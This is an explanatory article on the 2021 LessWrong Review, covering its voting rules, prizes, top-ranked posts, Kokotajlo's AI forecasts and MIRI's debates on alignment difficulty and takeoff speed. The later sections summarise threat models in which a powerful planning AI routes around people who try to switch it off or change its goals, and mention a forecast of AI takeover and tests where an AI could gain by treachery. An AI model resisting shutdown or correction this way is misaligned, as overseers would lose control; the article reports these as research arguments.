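# The 2021 LessWrong Review and how it ranked the year's AI alignment writing

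## How the review worked and who took part

LessWrong is a web forum about reasoning, science and the risks of artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI risk, started it in 2009. According to a history on the EA Forum, a related site for the effective altruism movement, activity had fallen to a fraction of its peak by 2015, and a full-time team relaunched the site in late 2017. That team became Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021 and ran the 2021 Review.

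Users vote on each other's posts and comments as they come out, and the votes a person receives add up to a score called karma. Early votes are weak evidence that an idea will last, so each winter users reassess posts that are at least a year old. By then the hype has faded and critics have had time to find the flaws. LessWrong likens this process to peer review. The 2021 Review, which covered posts written in 2021, was the fourth.

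The organisers also wanted to know how they were doing. One of them wrote in *The 2021 Review Phase*, the notice that opened the second stage, that the review had to allow for the answer "less overall progress this year". Some users had already remarked that the 2021 posts looked less exciting than those of earlier years. The organiser partly shared this impression but was unsure whether to trust it, and had no real method for comparing years.

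### From nomination to final ballot

The nomination vote opened on December 1, 2022 and ran for two weeks, closing at midnight Pacific time at the start of December 15. At least one user came to vote that afternoon and was surprised to find it closed. Users then had a month to write reviews, which are comments that evaluate a post in hindsight. The final vote followed, with the reviews displayed next to the ballot, and the process ended in February 2023.

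Only people who had registered before January 2021 could vote. Anyone could write a review, but the organisers had not made this obvious. One newer user nearly gave up on the event before finding this information deep in a comment thread.

A post needed at least two positive votes to reach the review stage, which matches LessWrong's standing description of the process. One positive vote was enough to put it on the voting dashboard, a page where other users could find it and vote on it too. The organisers announced the one-vote rule at the start. Later in the nomination period, one of them stated the two-vote requirement and changed the dashboard so that posts with only one vote were easy to spot.

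The published counts fit this reading. *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* reports 452 nominated posts, but a year later the organisers gave the 2021 figure as 291 in their notice for the review stage of *The LessWrong 2022 Review*. Most likely, 452 posts had at least one positive vote and 291 had at least two. The other 161 would then have had a single vote, which is plausible because an organiser found 128 such posts during the next year's nominations. It is less clear whether the software ever excluded a one-vote post that someone had reviewed.

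Negative votes did not count towards the two. One user wanted to mark down a prominent post but also thought the community should examine it, and an organiser suggested voting +1 for now and changing the vote later. The organisers argued about this again under the opening announcement of *The LessWrong 2022 Review*. One said that if a voter spends points to mark a post down, that is strong evidence that the post contains something to discuss. Another replied that many posts are bad and reviewers can't cover them all.

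A post needed one review to move from the review stage to the final vote. The published rule did not restrict who could write it, and many authors reviewed their own posts. Users could also add reviews after the deadline, during the final vote, and so get a late post onto the ballot. The organisers had noticed this in an earlier year and decided to leave it that way.

### What a vote cost

Voters chose among seven buttons: −9, −4, −1, 0, 1, 4 and 9. A 1 meant that the post was good, a 4 that it was quite important, and a 9 that it was a crucial piece of intellectual progress. The negative buttons meant that it was some mixture of misleading, harmful and unimportant. Each voter had 500 points. A 1 used 1 point, a 4 used 10 and a 9 used 45.

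A vote of strength *n* takes (*n*² + *n*)/2 points, according to a formula that the organisers had printed in a footnote to the final-vote notice of the *2020 Review*. This equals the sum 1 + 2 + … + *n*, so each further unit of strength on the same post takes one point more than the unit before it. The design is a version of quadratic voting, in which people can express a strong preference but must use disproportionately more points to do so. A vote of 9 takes an average of 5 points per unit of strength, a vote of 4 takes 2.5 and a vote of 1 takes 1.

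| Ballot | Points spent | Strength of each vote | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 nines | 495 | 9 | 99 |
| 50 fours | 500 | 4 | 200 |
| 500 ones | 500 | 1 | 500 |
| 20 nines | 900 | about 6.6 | about 132 |

The last row shows what happened to a voter who went over budget. The voter kept all their votes, but each one became weaker. Under the rule in the 2020 footnote, the software divides the points used for each vote by *x*/500, where *x* is the voter's total, and then solves the formula for the vote's new strength. Twenty votes of strength 9 use 900 points, which is 1.8 times the budget, so each vote drops from 45 points to 25. Solving (*n*² + *n*)/2 = 25 gives a strength of *n* ≈ 6.6.

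So a ballot with 20 nines carried more total strength than one with 11, although none of the 20 posts received the full 9. The organisers described the system as giving everyone past the threshold roughly the same total influence, which is true of points but not of summed strength. But summed strength isn't a good measure of influence either. A voter who gave a 4 to all 149 posts on the final ballot would have registered about 319 units of strength, far more than anyone voting selectively, without changing the posts' order.

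A commenter on the 2020 vote pointed out that a −1 vote uses only one point, so a voter could give one to nearly all of that year's 122 reviewed posts and still have about three quarters of their points left for favourites. With 149 posts on the ballot in the 2021 Review, doing the same would have left about 70%.

The final vote almost certainly used these buttons, on the 1, 4 and 9 scale, although the organisers said when the review opened that they might return to an older system in which voters fine-tuned the points on each post. They had published the same note, word for word, a year earlier in *The 2020 review*, and the 2020 final vote kept the buttons. In *Do you want quadratic voting in the Final Voting Phase?*, an organiser leaned towards keeping them that year because a separate system didn't seem worth the extra complexity. *Vote in the LessWrong review! (LW 2022 Review voting phase)*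 describes the same buttons and the same 500 points for the vote on 2022's posts. The published results for 2021 also have dots in graded sizes for "good", "important" and "extremely important".

### Turnout

By the end of nominations, 139 people had taken part, casting 1,815 votes and writing 72 reviews. That is about 13 votes per person, though the votes were probably spread unevenly. Partway through the 2020 Review, 102 of the 175 people who had voted had cast fewer than five votes.

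In total, 238 people voted. Of the 452 nominated posts, 149 had at least one review and so made the ballot. The ballot was longer than the previous year's, for which a commenter on the final-vote notice of the *2020 Review* counted 122 reviewed posts. Users published about 4,250 posts in 2021, so roughly a tenth were nominated and 3.5% reached the final vote.

Two thirds of the nominated posts dropped out because nobody reviewed them. This gave reviewers, including newer users who couldn't vote, a lot of influence over the ballot. The organisers steered reviewers towards posts that established users liked. They built a Quick Review page listing ten unreviewed posts, chosen by the nomination votes of people with 1,000 or more karma, and showed a front-page request to write three reviews only to people with that much karma. Halfway through the review month, they recalculated the nomination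 totals so that reviewers could see which posts were likely to win. They did this only once because continuous updates would have encouraged strategic voting.

### Writing from outside the site

The only really new feature of the 2021 review was that users could nominate work published elsewhere. They had to create a post linking to it and tell the moderators, who would backdate the link to 2021. The organisers admitted that this was a last-minute idea and possibly a terrible one. They wanted to know whether the best LessWrong post of the year was only the tenth best thing the community had read, and they wanted influential outside ideas to face the same scrutiny as posts on the site.

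The option to submit writing from outside LessWrong had little effect. The clearest example of its use is Lars Doucet's series on the blog Astral Codex Ten about Georgism, the doctrine that governments should tax the value of land. A user submitted the series, it reached the final ballot, and Doucet received $100, according to *Prizes for the 2021 Review*. One organiser later conceded, in the discussion under *Review AI Alignment posts*, that the team had not promoted the option heavily. The team had also never asked alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue what people intend, to send in the work they thought most noteworthy. The results are therefore weak evidence of how LessWrong's posts compared with writing elsewhere.

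As in the 2020 Review, the organisers also asked people to vote on how important a post was as an intellectual contribution, whether or not it would suit a printed book. The earliest reviews had officially been votes on what to include in an anthology, which disadvantaged tedious but important work and anything too long to print. When the 2021 Review opened, the team still intended to make at least one book from it. They later dropped the plan because each year's set had taken four or five months of staff time, and the books lost money once the organisers counted that time.

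### Paying for reviews

The organisers paid for reviews they found useful, mostly between $50 and $200 each. They posted three rounds of awards, totalling 31 prizes and about $3,300, but described the list as rough and subject to edits. Nine prizes went to authors reviewing their own posts. Two of the $200 awards went to reviews of AI posts, one about forecasting from computing power and one about a technical report on alignment.

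The organisers most wanted reviews to give readers new information, such as a fact, a rebuttal of a key argument, or a use for the post that nobody had considered. They placed little value on general praise, and asked reviewers who had found a post helpful to name two specific occasions when it helped and explain how. They also asked for advice on repairing posts that were valuable but badly argued, and for attempts to work out what several posts added up to. They welcomed short reviews, partly because these would be easier to print.

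One organiser hoped the review could help alignment researchers, who had often complained that their field lacked a review process. *Review AI Alignment posts* asked them to try this one on the 88 nominated alignment posts. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher named in the appeal, was doubtful. Shah thought that much alignment work was conceptually confused, but that reviewers were unlikely to catch what the authors had missed and would mostly repeat "the same old cruxes and disagreements" about whether the work was worth doing at all. Shah wanted a review to check the details, but didn't expect LessWrong's commenters to do that, partly because few of them knew enough machine learning. Shah already gave authors private feedback, and guessed that making it fit for the public would take perhaps ten times the work.

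An organiser replied that researchers with this complaint presumably trusted their own judgment over that of the writers who frustrated them, so they could write the good reviews themselves. The organiser was less sure that this would be worth their time. Checking a post's details closely might be more useful soon after publication than two years later, and colleagues had already done this for some posts in a private document before publication. The organiser also argued that if the most popular alignment posts were controversial, it would be useful to have that on record. Shah answered that everybody in the field already knew it.

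## The winning posts and what the ranking measures

The three highest-ranked posts of 2021 are about reasoning and social life, while four of the top ten are about AI. Two of those four, *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* and *What 2026 looks like*, are forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk.

| Rank | Post | Author | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong Evidence is Common | Mark Xu | How ordinary events, such as hearing a stranger's name, can justify very large changes of belief |
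| 2 | "PR" is corrosive; "reputation" is not | Anna Salamon | Why protecting a reputation is a healthier aim than managing impressions |
| 3 | Your Cheerful Price | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Asking people what payment would make them glad to do a task |
| 4 | ARC's first technical report: Eliciting Latent Knowledge | Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu | Getting an AI to report what it knows when people can't check |
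| 5 | This Can't Go On | Holden Karnofsky | Why today's rate of economic growth can't last even 10,000 more years |
| 6 | Rationalism before the Sequences | Eric S. Raymond | The intellectual ancestors of LessWrong |
| 7 | Lies, Damn Lies, and Fabricated Options | Duncan Sabien | The mistake of comparing real choices with an impossible one |
| 8 | *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* | Daniel Kokotajlo | What AI researchers could build with a trillion times more computing power |
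| 9 | *What 2026 looks like* | Daniel Kokotajlo | A year-by-year story of AI from 2022 to 2026 |
| 10 | Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty | Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky | A debate about how hard alignment is |

### How many of the winners are about AI

The counts below group posts by main subject. Alignment research includes stories of how alignment could fail and alignment researchers' theory of agents. AI forecasting covers what AI will be able to do and when. The last column covers the 27 posts that won $400 or more.

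| Main subject | Top 10 | Top 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 2 | 8 |
| AI forecasting | 2 | 2 |
| Reasoning or social life | 5 | 11 |
| Anything else | 1 | 6 |

AI accounts for 10 of the 27 posts. The "anything else" row includes a guide to signing up for cryonics, a history of factory safety, and a post on why trees are not a single branch of the evolutionary tree.

Some of these classifications are debatable. The count includes "Finite Factored Sets" by Scott Garrabrant and "Selection Theorems" by John Wentworth as alignment research, although a reader could take them for pure theory. Leaving them out gives 8. The count excludes Karnofsky's two posts, "This Can't Go On" and "All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild", which belong to a series arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history. Adding them to the original 10 gives 12 and raises the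 number in the top ten from four to five.

### The prizes

Raymond Arnold, the Lightcone organiser who awarded the prizes, ranked the posts mainly by a weighted score in which votes from users with 1,000 or more karma counted three times. Two posts scored well above the rest. A cluster of six or seven followed, and the remaining scores declined smoothly with no obvious cutoff. Arnold judged these groups by eye, as he explains in *Prizes for the 2021 Review*. The top two posts won $800 each, the next eight $600 and the next seventeen $400. Another thirty received honourable mentions, normally worth $100.

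The drop from 2nd place to 3rd reflects a visible gap in the votes, but a difference of a few places further down, such as between 20th and 25th, probably means very little.

Arnold also overrode the votes in a few places. The Ngo and Yudkowsky debate's vote total did not place it in the $600 cluster, and he found it hard to read, but he included it because it had started some of the most important conversations in alignment. Vanessa Kosoy's "Infra-Bayesian physicalism", a mathematical theory of how an agent can reason about a world it is part of, had too few medium and strong votes for an honourable mention, but Arnold gave it one anyway. He admitted that he didn't really understand the theory, but whenever someone tried to explain it, he got the feeling that it would one day be important.

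He refused to give a prize to "Elephant seal 2", which came 39th by weighted score and 38th in the published ranking. He also refused to give one to the review with the second-highest karma, which was a review of that post.

The awards add up to $16,300, or $15,300 without the $1,000 that Karnofsky declined to avoid a potential conflict of interest. Wentworth received the most, $2,800 for ten posts. The $16,300 is $200 more than the listed posts account for. Half of the difference is an award to the alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris, whose post is missing from the list, and the other half probably comes from paying two co-authors $100 each for the same post.

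Arnold wanted to pay significantly more in prizes, and said he would have before the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had funded projects in this community. But he wasn't sure how rewarding the prizes were, since many winners already worked full-time at organisations that gave them time to write.

### A trillion times more computing power

An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten, so twelve of them make a trillion. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo imagines that computers suddenly became a trillion times faster in 2016. What would AI researchers have built by the end of 2020, using only the ideas they had at the time? DeepMind trained AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft, with about 10²³ arithmetic operations. In the thought experiment it could have used 10³⁵. Kokotajlo sketches five projects:

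- **OmegaStar** is a version of AlphaStar the size of a human brain. Its developers train it on the 30,000 games in an online game store and on predicting text, images and video.
- **Amp(GPT-7)** starts with a language model of 10¹⁷ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Programs split a task into parts and hand each part to a copy of the model, and an evolutionary search keeps the arrangements that work best.
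- **Crystal Nights** is simulated evolution in a planet-sized virtual world. Cotra had estimated that this would take 10⁴¹ operations, so the researchers would have to be a million times more efficient than natural evolution.
- **Skunkworks** combines very detailed engineering simulations with an automated search through designs.
- **Neuromorph** is a rough copy of a scanned human brain. Researchers fill in the missing details at random and then search for versions that do something intelligent.

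Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that by the end of 2020 this world would have had transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He would have said 99% based only on his own reasoning, but lowered the figure to allow for unknowns and other people's judgment.

The number matters because of Cotra's forecasting model, whose central input is a probability distribution over how much computation it would take to train a transformative system with current knowledge. The median was roughly 10³⁵ operations, which amounts to answering 50% where Kokotajlo answered 90%. Kokotajlo estimated that someone who answered 80% should expect transformative AI around 2040 instead of around 2050, all else equal.

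One commenter challenged Kokotajlo on Neuromorph by asking why nobody had produced a convincing simulated worm. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, so the same kind of search would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations and cost roughly $3. Kokotajlo replied that worms are harder to simulate per neuron, because their genes specify each neuron so precisely, and that Neuromorph only had to produce something competent, not a faithful copy. The commenter pointed out that even if worms were a hundred times harder, the search would still cost only $300. Kokotajlo became less confident in Neuromorph. After this and other objections, he lowered his overall answer from 90% to 80%, though he also became surer that he was basically right.

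The most useful review came from nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who writes about language models. Forecasters usually imagine a technology and ask how much computing power it would need. This assumes the technology would be a sensible use of that much power, when there might be an easier way to get the same result. Kokotajlo instead fixed the amount of computing power and asked what people could do with it, which nostalgebraist considered an important contribution.

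The five examples impressed nostalgebraist much less, because they describe what goes into each project but leave the reader to assume that the results would be amazing. Skunkworks, for instance, amounts to the claim that more computing power would presumably help with engineering simulations. Researchers could already run a smaller version of Amp's evolutionary search with GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. Kokotajlo's search has 50,000 generations and the GPT-3 one would have about 1,600, but nothing in the post indicates what either search would achieve.

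Kokotajlo largely accepted this. He said his main aim was to identify the disagreement that most affected people's forecasts. He had left out arguments for the designs partly for lack of space, and he had also felt uneasy about publishing a persuasive case for how to build a very powerful AI. Arnold, who gave the review one of the $200 awards, wrote in *The 2021 Review Phase* that he hadn't really understood the point of the post until he read the review.

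The criticism seems to deserve more weight than the 90% figure, which rests mostly on intuition. Later progress can't show whether that figure was right, because developers have combined extra computing power with ideas that nobody had in 2020.

### The forecast of 2026

Kokotajlo's other winner is much easier to check. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had come true, and continued this way to 2026. He expected reality to diverge quickly from the story, but he challenged anyone who criticized him for this to produce an equally detailed and more accurate story that they had written in 2021.

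He reviewed the post himself after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and still thought it was great. ChatGPT's reception had reassured him that he was right to put chatbots at the centre, and he had become a bit less worried about AI propaganda. He also wanted to put on record that AI takes over the world in his unfinished draft for 2027. Many readers who expected advanced AI to be more than twenty years away had found the published part plausible, and he thought they hadn't noticed where it was heading.

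Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the story with Kokotajlo. These are some of the main predictions and how they turned out:

| Year | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI companies earn back their training costs within a year or so | Right: OpenAI's revenue was running at over $2 billion a year by the end of 2023 |
| 2024 | The US and China are in a full-scale battle over chips | Right, but it began in 2022 |
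| 2024 | New factories start to ease the chip shortage | Wrong: the factories ran late and the shortage got worse |
| 2024 | AI-powered propaganda is widespread | Mostly wrong, though Kokotajlo remains unsure how much there is |
| 2025 | Developers care less about making models bigger and more about letting them work for longer before answering | Right |
| 2025 | AI matches expert humans at the negotiation game Diplomacy, and the same methods lead to useful agents | A good Diplomacy AI arrived in 2022, but agents came from training on maths, coding and web research |
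| 2026 | AI assistants finally do useful work | Right |
| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots | Too low: Kokotajlo puts the number in the billions |
| 2026 | The internet splits into territories with rival ideologies and separate software | Wrong |

Some of Kokotajlo's smaller predictions are more striking. He wrote that researchers would set up situations in which an AI could gain by treachery, get confusing results and struggle to convince anyone with them. Collier thought this had happened a lot in 2025. Kokotajlo also expected companies to move away from chatbots that flatly deny having feelings, which he counts as partly right. He predicted that by 2025 an AI would have written most of a LessWrong post with more than 100 karma. This apparently didn't happen, as neither he nor Collier could recall one.

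Jonny Spicer scored the 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), and judged 19 completely right, 9 ambiguous or partly right, and 7 wrong. Accuracy fell from 7 out of 9 for 2022 to 7 out of 16 for 2024. Kokotajlo did better on technical claims than on social ones, and if anything he underestimated what AI would be able to do. The scoring took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, so the exact counts don't mean much. The prediction that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models was among those that impressed Spicer most, but Collier counts it as a partial miss.

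These judges were not very independent. Collier's piece is an interview with Kokotajlo. Scott Alexander had worked with Kokotajlo on a later forecast when he wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that Kokotajlo "got it all right", and then listed exceptions. But all three retrospectives identify errors, and Alexander and Collier name several of the same ones, including the predictions about propaganda and the date of the chip restrictions. In 2025, one LessWrong user suggested that the best-informed people of 2021 might have found the story a fairly boring default. Even so, few people wrote down their expectations in this much detail, and the record is very good for a five-year forecast.

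The voters could know little of this, because only the first of the story's five years was over when they cast their final votes. Ninth place shows that they valued the forecast at that point, but the ranking looks too low in hindsight.

### Whether a vote can judge alignment research

Kokotajlo attached dates to his predictions, so readers could eventually compare them with events. Most alignment research can't be tested this way. Oliver Habryka, the head of Lightcone, knew this when he appealed for reviews of alignment posts in January 2023. He had hesitated to set up an official review process because the field had no shared standards of quality and he lacked the time to run one well. He hoped the LessWrong Review could serve as a test bed and a stopgap.

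Shlegeris shared Rohin Shah's doubt that reviewers would catch what the authors had missed. Another commenter replied that reviewers could help without having better judgment than authors, as long as they made different mistakes. Shah conceded the point but still didn't expect reviewers to catch much.

Arnold then looked at the alignment posts leading at the time and guessed that Shah's complaint about confused or unargued work applied only to the Ngo and Yudkowsky debate and perhaps to Christiano's "Another (outer) alignment failure story". Shah agreed that some of the leading posts were free of these faults, but he mainly doubted the reviewers, and thought that a review by a randomly chosen alignment researcher would not be very useful for any of the leading posts.

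Shah did see value in carefully checking the details, because this would help a reader decide how far to trust a piece of evidence. Reviews of the big picture, by contrast, mostly repeated arguments that Shah had already spent around six months in total debating with other researchers.

One participant suggested splitting each review into two parts, one on whether the work is important and one on whether the details hold up. This person thought academic reviewers assess both, while LessWrong users mostly assess importance. Another had been considering a journal that would pay for thorough reviews and deliver them within about two weeks.

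The final vote doesn't make this distinction, since a voter gives each post a single score for its importance. That works reasonably well for practical advice, which readers can try out. "Your Cheerful Price" received more reviews than any other post, many of them from people who said it had helped them. Few voters could test a proposal in alignment theory this way, so for those posts the ranking mostly reflects how important voters believed the work to be. Shah's objection to using the ranking as a check on correctness therefore seems sound.

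### Comparing 2021 with other years

The ranking also cannot show whether 2021 was a weak year, as some users thought. One had read through all the 2021 posts with more than 100 karma and felt excited about very few. Another, who loved the printed collections from the first two reviews, looked at the new ballot and wondered where the good posts were.

Arnold answered that totals from different years aren't comparable, because the number of voters changes and people don't vote consistently. The team had considered software that would ask users to compare pairs of posts, but it seemed like too much engineering work. As a rough substitute, he suggested dividing each post's score by the number of voters and counting how many posts passed a given threshold. He also let users look up their old votes, so they could see how many posts they had given a 9 in the previous review.

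Arnold thought the year might have been better than its disappointing list of posts suggested. He believed the MIRI conversations had produced important progress, but that it was spread too thinly for him to name many posts that had each taught him a distinct idea.

*Voting Results for the 2021 Review*, published in February 2023, promised a "Best of 2021" in the form of books or online collections. No printed book appeared. A year later, along with the results for 2022, the organisers announced the LeastWrong, a web page that shows the top 50 posts from each year sorted into categories. They also gave the winning posts large illustrations, which one user found distracting. By the published ranking, the top 50 for 2021 includes "Elephant seal 2" but not "Infra-Bayesian physicalism", which came 51st.

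## How the MIRI conversations fared

The MIRI conversations are chat logs about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Arnold saw important but diffuse progress in them. Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set up a Discord server to discuss its disagreements with outside researchers. Most of the discussion took place between September and November 2021. Rob Bensinger edited the logs into posts, but MIRI deliberately kept them raw. The first post, for example, includes a discussion of whether to start an hour earlier next time.

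*Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* gives the affiliations of the outside participants, who included Richard Ngo of OpenAI, Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy and Carl Shulman of the Future of Humanity Institute. Nate Soares of MIRI moderated some sessions and sometimes joined in.

### Where the posts came

Bensinger, in *2021 MIRI Conversations*, lists fifteen posts, counting a closing question-and-answer thread. Five of them appear in the final ranking:

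| Rank | Post | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty | Chat log |
| 49 | Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds" | Chat log |
| 94 | Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works | Essay by Yudkowsky |
| 100 | Ngo and Yudkowsky on AI capability gains | Chat log |
| 107 | Soares, Tallinn, and Yudkowsky discuss AGI cognition | Chat log |

Besides the $600 prize for the first of these, Arnold gave "Takeoff Speeds" a $100 honourable mention in *Prizes for the 2021 Review*.

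Two related posts came out shortly before the series. Soares's comments on a report about power-seeking AI by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith came 35th, ahead of every log but one. "Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions" came 58th. In it Yudkowsky calls the situation "incredibly grim", because he thinks the field has made almost no progress on alignment and he has no promising ideas of his own. He expects success to require some development that his picture of the world rules out. He prefers steps that would help in many scenarios to betting on any one such development. These steps include finding exceptional new researchers and building the capacity to run large alignment experiments in secret.

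At least five instalments from 2021 are missing from *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*. All five come from the middle part of the series, which is mainly about Christiano's disagreement with Yudkowsky. Each lacked either a review or enough nominations, but it isn't clear which. Ngo's write-up of his own case is also missing, but it may count as a 2022 post, since MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) lists it among the last instalments.

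These gaps affect how the ranks can be interpreted, because voters could judge Yudkowsky's essay on biology-inspired timelines but not Holden Karnofsky's reply to it, and only the first of Christiano's debates with Yudkowsky.

### Whether powerful AI has to be agentic

Yudkowsky's debate with Ngo centres on what he calls a pivotal act, an action drastic enough to prevent anyone from later destroying the world with AGI. He expected the first developers to have between three months and two years to carry one out before somebody more careless caught up. Shah's (2022) newsletter summary of the debate starts from the claim that either someone uses AI for a pivotal act or the world ends.

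An AI capable of a pivotal act would need a plan that works in the real world, against obstacles that nobody can list in advance. Yudkowsky thinks the only practical way to get such a plan is a powerful search through possible courses of action that picks those scoring highest on reaching the outcome. He calls this consequentialism, though an AI could do it without having any ethical theory. Such a search is dangerous by default because a plan that gets around obstacles will also tend to get around people who try to stop it.

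Soares explained this last step with an analogy to a laser. To hit a small, distant target, the laser needs mechanisms that refocus it in fog and redirect it when it meets a mirror. A person who switches off the AI is like fog, and a person who changes its goal is like a mirror. The designers want a plan that corrects for every disturbance except these, which Soares considered a very unnatural request.

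Ngo proposed an AI that only answers questions. Given a hypothetical scenario, it would describe the best plan for reaching some goal. It would have to reason about consequences, but it would not choose its answers to cause any outcome. Yudkowsky thought this might be slightly safer, but that people would greatly overestimate the benefit. He argued that the difference between this AI and one that pursues goals in the real world could be one line of code, because someone could enter the real world as the scenario. In his view, the danger comes from the strength of the search for a plan, regardless of who carries it out.

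Ngo also questioned how far the abstraction applies to the systems that matter most, the first ones to exceed human ability. People are intelligent, yet they vary a great deal in how single-mindedly they pursue goals, partly because of their upbringing. Training might affect an early AGI in a similar way. Ngo therefore found it plausible that developers would build AIs that understand the world much better than people do but are much less agentic, meaning less inclined to form large-scale goals and pursue them for a long time. Such an AI might be superhuman at alignment research before it was superhuman at seeking power.

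Yudkowsky answered with an argument about coherence. Suppose someone trades five apples for an item on Monday, trades the item for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. They have lost an apple for nothing. Training that rewards results will remove this kind of waste, and a system with little of it left behaves roughly as if it were maximising a single quantity. On this view, human thinking works to the extent that it approximates that pattern.

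He said "by default" because he thought researchers could build a superintelligence with almost any peculiarity, even a belief that 2 + 2 = 5, if they had a textbook from the future. Without one, he thought, they wouldn't work out how in the time available. Ngo didn't claim to know a method that would work. In his published log with Yudkowsky, he says he is uncertain over a broad range of possible difficulties, and that the evidence of the previous decade suggests an easier problem.

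Their second debate, on capability gains, got stuck on whether consequentialism predicts anything specific about these systems, which Ngo doubted. He then argued in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* that AIs had already met several grand challenges, including chess, with far less generality than people had expected to be necessary. He expected the same in many types of scientific research.

A short exchange in the comments addresses the central disagreement more directly than much of the log. One reader asked why alignment should be harder to teach than competence, and why good values wouldn't generalise along with skill if developers reward good answers while they can still understand them. Another replied that almost any complex, long-term reward teaches competence, but a slightly wrong reward may not teach alignment at all. The first reader moved towards this view after failing to find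 a natural counterexample to the idea that power changes how an agent behaves.

### A reviewer's regret

One reviewer, apparently Oliver Habryka, called the alignment-difficulty log perhaps the best of the dialogues. He found Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments important and obvious, and thought many people in the field also found them compelling. But he thought the field was structurally unable to act on them, because many jobs and grants depend on the arguments being false. People who accept the arguments also have little to organise around, because they don't know how to solve the problem.

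He wrote that he had spent about two years investing in a community that planned as if the arguments were wrong, and that this had mostly made the world worse. He considered it one of the biggest mistakes of his life, and thought he would have avoided it if he had engaged more closely with the dialogues. Someone pointed out in his defence that the post was not yet two years old. He answered that he had helped edit an early version and had known the contents for 18 to 20 months.

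This explains his complaint about the format, which was that participants kept asking "why not X?" when he wanted to know what to do next. He suggested a conversation between Yudkowsky and someone who already agreed about the difficulty, such as Soares or John Wentworth. His account is strong evidence that the log mattered to an influential reader, but weaker evidence that it is persuasive, since he says he agreed with the arguments.

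A commenter replied that Yudkowsky had been quite wrong. They said GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, showed that a system could be fairly intelligent without being an agent, because it simulates text and has no aims of its own. If this held for stronger models, many of the hard problems would never arise. The commenter's one large reservation was that economic pressure would probably lead people to hand over more and more control, because an agent that finishes a job by itself is much faster than an assistant that waits for a person at every step.

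The log ranked 107th got a less favorable review. In the log, Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who funds work on AI risk, comments on summaries of the Ngo debate, and Yudkowsky replies at length. The reviewer enjoyed seeing how insiders talk to each other, and noticed that Tallinn kept having to explain that he had asked a different question. But the reviewer saw little substantive progress since 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether an AI could rapidly improve itself far beyond human level. The reviewer thought both debates neglected how few AI systems did anything sophisticated in the physical world. Another user objected that robot cars already existed, and the reviewer asked whether that user had ever ridden in one without a safety driver.

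### Sudden or gradual progress

Hanson had expected gradual change, and Christiano defended a version of that view in a 2018 essay called "Takeoff Speeds". He made it testable by predicting that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes average growth of about 19% a year, several times the normal rate, so Christiano's slow takeoff would still be an extraordinary upheaval. But people would have some years of very powerful AI before anything overwhelming happened.

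Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already transforms the economy. He expects investors to fund the earlier AI, because if a project can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half as much to train one that would only transform the world.

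Yudkowsky expected the world economy to carry on at about its usual pace until, in his words, "everybody falls over dead". He accepted that every invention has precursors, but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology has even 10% of the impact. The first nuclear reactor, for example, was nearly working an hour before it started. A reaction dies out when each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, but keeps growing at 1.001. He thought an AI that improves itself could cross a similar threshold. Regulation would also hold back weaker systems, since an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour can't shorten the months of approval that follow.

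The hardest case for Christiano is the difference between chimpanzees and humans, who have similar brains, though only humans build power stations. Christiano answered that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful at every stage. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point because a fairly small number of genetic changes had opened up a huge range of new abilities at once. He concluded that there must be designs that generalise this widely, and that an AI project might come across one suddenly.

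He also thought Christiano's picture required everyone to know the route to AGI in advance and to be investing in it already, whereas the Wright brothers and the builders of the first nuclear reactor had worked far from where most of the money was going. The commenter Nisan found this too black and white, because gradual progress rules out one secret that unlocks everything but leaves room for many medium-sized discoveries by different groups.

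The question is hard to settle partly because the answer depends on what people measure. In the comments on the log by Yudkowsky and Christiano, Matthew Barnett showed that GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of trend on one standard measure of text prediction. The writer Gwern replied that nobody had been impressed by that number. People were shocked by what the model could do, and they could not have used a smooth curve to predict when each ability would appear. Christiano said he would happily use trends to predict benchmarks, revenue or anything else Yudkowsky chose.

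Yudkowsky found it hard to name a disagreement, because he and Christiano both expected the near future to follow existing trends. After a long search they found one clear difference, over whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more. Christiano started below 4%, then looked through some past Olympiad papers and settled on 8%. He also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025 at 4%.

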